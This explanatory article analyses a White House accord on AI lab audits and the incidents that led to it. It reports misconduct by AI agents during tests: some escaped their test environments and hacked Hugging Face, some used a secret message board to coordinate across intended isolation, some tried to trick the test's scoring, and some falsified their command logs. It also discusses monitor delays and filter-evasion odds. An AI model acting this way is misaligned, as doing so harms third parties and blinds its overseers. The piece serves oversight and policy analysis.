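The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

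The accord's results are not yet known because its first deadline has not passed. Auditors are due to start a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against. An auditor that starts early could point out gaps in a draft of the standards, but one that helps write them will later be judging its own work. The accord also sets no date by which an auditor must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

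The accord doesn't set a standard for passing an audit, require anyone to publish the results or penalize companies for breaking their promises. If an auditor reported that a company's monitoring missed half of all escapes from its test environments, the company could keep the report secret and release its next model on schedule. The accord wouldn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop the release. A company that lied about having an auditor might be punished under other laws, which cover some false statements to investors and consumers, but the accord wouldn't penalize it for failing to hire one.

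The task force could put pressure on the companies. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but its first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

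### The incidents behind the accord

The accord followed several incidents involving AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. During tests, some agents reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic had reported four such cases by the time of the accord, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

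In the best-documented case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The main attack began on 8 July 2026 and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

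In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

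If the report is accurate, better monitoring would have solved only part of the problem, because executives did not act on what their staff told them. Executives could also dismiss an auditor's warning. The accord's board committee might prevent this if warnings reach it and its members are willing to overrule the executives.

### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including their written reasoning. They published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

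OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents used a secret message board. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The researchers also found that, contrary to a common account, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system, and less to steal answers.

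In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. These were small experiments that were easy to notice, but auditors rely on such records to find out what a model did.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and mostly to the week of 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, how well OpenAI had investigated itself, and whether its planned fixes would help. The researchers also could not query the internal model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

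The public therefore learned about the missed warnings from OpenAI's report and journalists. The independent researchers could explain what the agents did, but the terms they worked under kept them from judging why OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop it. An auditor of safety controls would need to answer that question.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they were not fully independent of it. OpenAI chose them, decided what they could see and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers stated that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the researchers' access to future incidents depended on OpenAI's goodwill. That reader wanted investigators to have the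 access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Another reader defended OpenAI, noting that it had planned a two-day visit and twice let the researchers return for more data.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI covered the cost of the AI they used to review so many transcripts quickly, which would have been about $400,000 at normal prices. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The researchers found no specific evidence that the reviewer had understated this on purpose, but an auditor free to choose its tools could have had a rival company's model check the same transcripts.

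OpenAI published its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day and acknowledged in it that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring of agents and was doing more to keep models under test off the internet. It is unclear whether the outside investigation led to any of these changes. The researchers did not verify them, since they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

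METR had already proposed a more regular system in July, shortly after the attack became public. Companies would log cases of agents misbehaving, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The accord requires outside auditors to assess controls, but not independent investigations after an incident.

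### What an auditor would check

Outside specialists already test some models for particular dangers, such as hacking ability or deception. But Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say there is little evidence that anyone independently checks whether a whole company manages its risks well. Their paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, proposes that AI companies adopt internal audit, which is standard at banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board on whether its controls are effective. The paper divides the work into three levels, which an external auditor could also use.

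Model-level audits check what a model can do and whether its built-in protections work. For example, an auditor might send a model 500 disguised requests for help with making a weapon and find that its filters miss 10. At that 2% failure rate, someone who tries 50 equally good disguises has about a 64% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming each attempt is independent. These tests give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as users invent new disguises and companies change their models.

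Auditors of the systems around a model check safeguards such as access controls, monitoring and emergency response. Without warning the monitoring staff, an auditor could run a harmless program that tries to leave a sealed test environment, then measure how long an alert takes to reach someone who can shut the test down. In the Hugging Face case, the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, 11 days after the main attack began. Ordinary computer security auditors can do much of this work, and the results stay valid for longer. However, the speed of an alert doesn't show how dangerous the model would be if it escaped.

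At the level of governance, auditors check who makes decisions and what those people know. They could select 20 safety warnings that staff had raised in the past year and trace who received each one, who decided what to do and whether the board heard about it. At OpenAI, such a check might have covered the May sighting and the June alert. This kind of audit is the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, but a company can pass it with good paperwork while its technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents. It still left known software flaws unrepaired, and hackers exploited them in 2017.

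The accord calls for auditors to assess whether controls work, which could include all three levels. But it doesn't define the scope, so a company could order only a governance review and describe it as the promised audit.

### How often, and with what access

Companies commonly audit their riskiest activities once a year. Gomez and colleagues doubt that this is enough for AI companies, which they say release a major model about every 110 days. Three new models could appear between yearly audits. They suggest keeping yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and reviewing models or fast-changing safeguards more often, particularly after an incident. A rapid review provides only limited assurance and still takes six to eight weeks. That is between a third and a half of the time between releases, so an auditor could still be at work when the company wants to launch.

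Access is a harder problem, because auditors need information that would be dangerous if it leaked. An outside firm that does all the work needs the widest access to a company's secrets. Employees can work within the company's existing security, but they may seem to be checking their own work. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent head of internal audit plans the work and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive evidence can then stay with the internal staff.

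METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI shows the drawback of that protection. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. An honest company can reassure outsiders this way, but an auditor who relies on the company's responses may not detect a false answer.

### Who should have the final say

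The administration justifies the accord by saying that AI companies can police themselves. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", and David Sacks, an adviser on AI, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. An executive order in June had already set up a government review of the most capable models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes that review as voluntary too.

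Self-policing has practical advantages. The companies know their systems better than any regulator, and they can hire auditors within months, whereas a law could take years. They also have a commercial reason to reassure the public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. But a company can gain that confidence from a weak audit if customers can't tell it from a thorough one. OpenAI also missed warnings for weeks, which suggests that a company that knows its system well may still fail to notice a problem or act on it.

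Some audit firms want rules for their own profession. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent checks on auditors' work and reports that clearly state what they left out. An auditor at another firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut.

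Both firms have a commercial interest in strict qualifications, which would bring work to established auditors and keep out cheaper competitors. Their criticism is still sound, because the accord would let a company hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them. But under the proposed rules, companies would still choose and pay their auditors, as they did in Gujarat, where auditors reported far too few violations. The rules would also let a company continue as before after a damning report.

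Advocates of legislation want the government to be able to intervene. Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start". In November he proposed a law for the most advanced AI companies that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and place evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

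| | Who sets the rules for audits | Who decides how to respond to a bad result | Who can block training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | The company's managers and board | The company |
| Rules sought by audit firms | Professional or accreditation bodies | The company's managers and board | The company |
| Amodei's proposed law | Legislators or a government agency | The company, subject to the law | The company, and the government for risky training |

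The accord allows that its measures may eventually become law or regulation. Legislators might learn from a year of audits which tests are practical. Companies might also cite the audits to argue that a law is unnecessary, even if nobody outside the companies has seen the results.

Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic's rivals too, which addresses the company's objection to pausing alone. But large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones, a problem Desai raises about audits, and officials could misuse a power to block training. A government that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over the company's limits on military use might block training over a dispute unrelated to safety. Published criteria and a right to appeal to a court would reduce that risk, though an appeal could delay an urgent order to stop.
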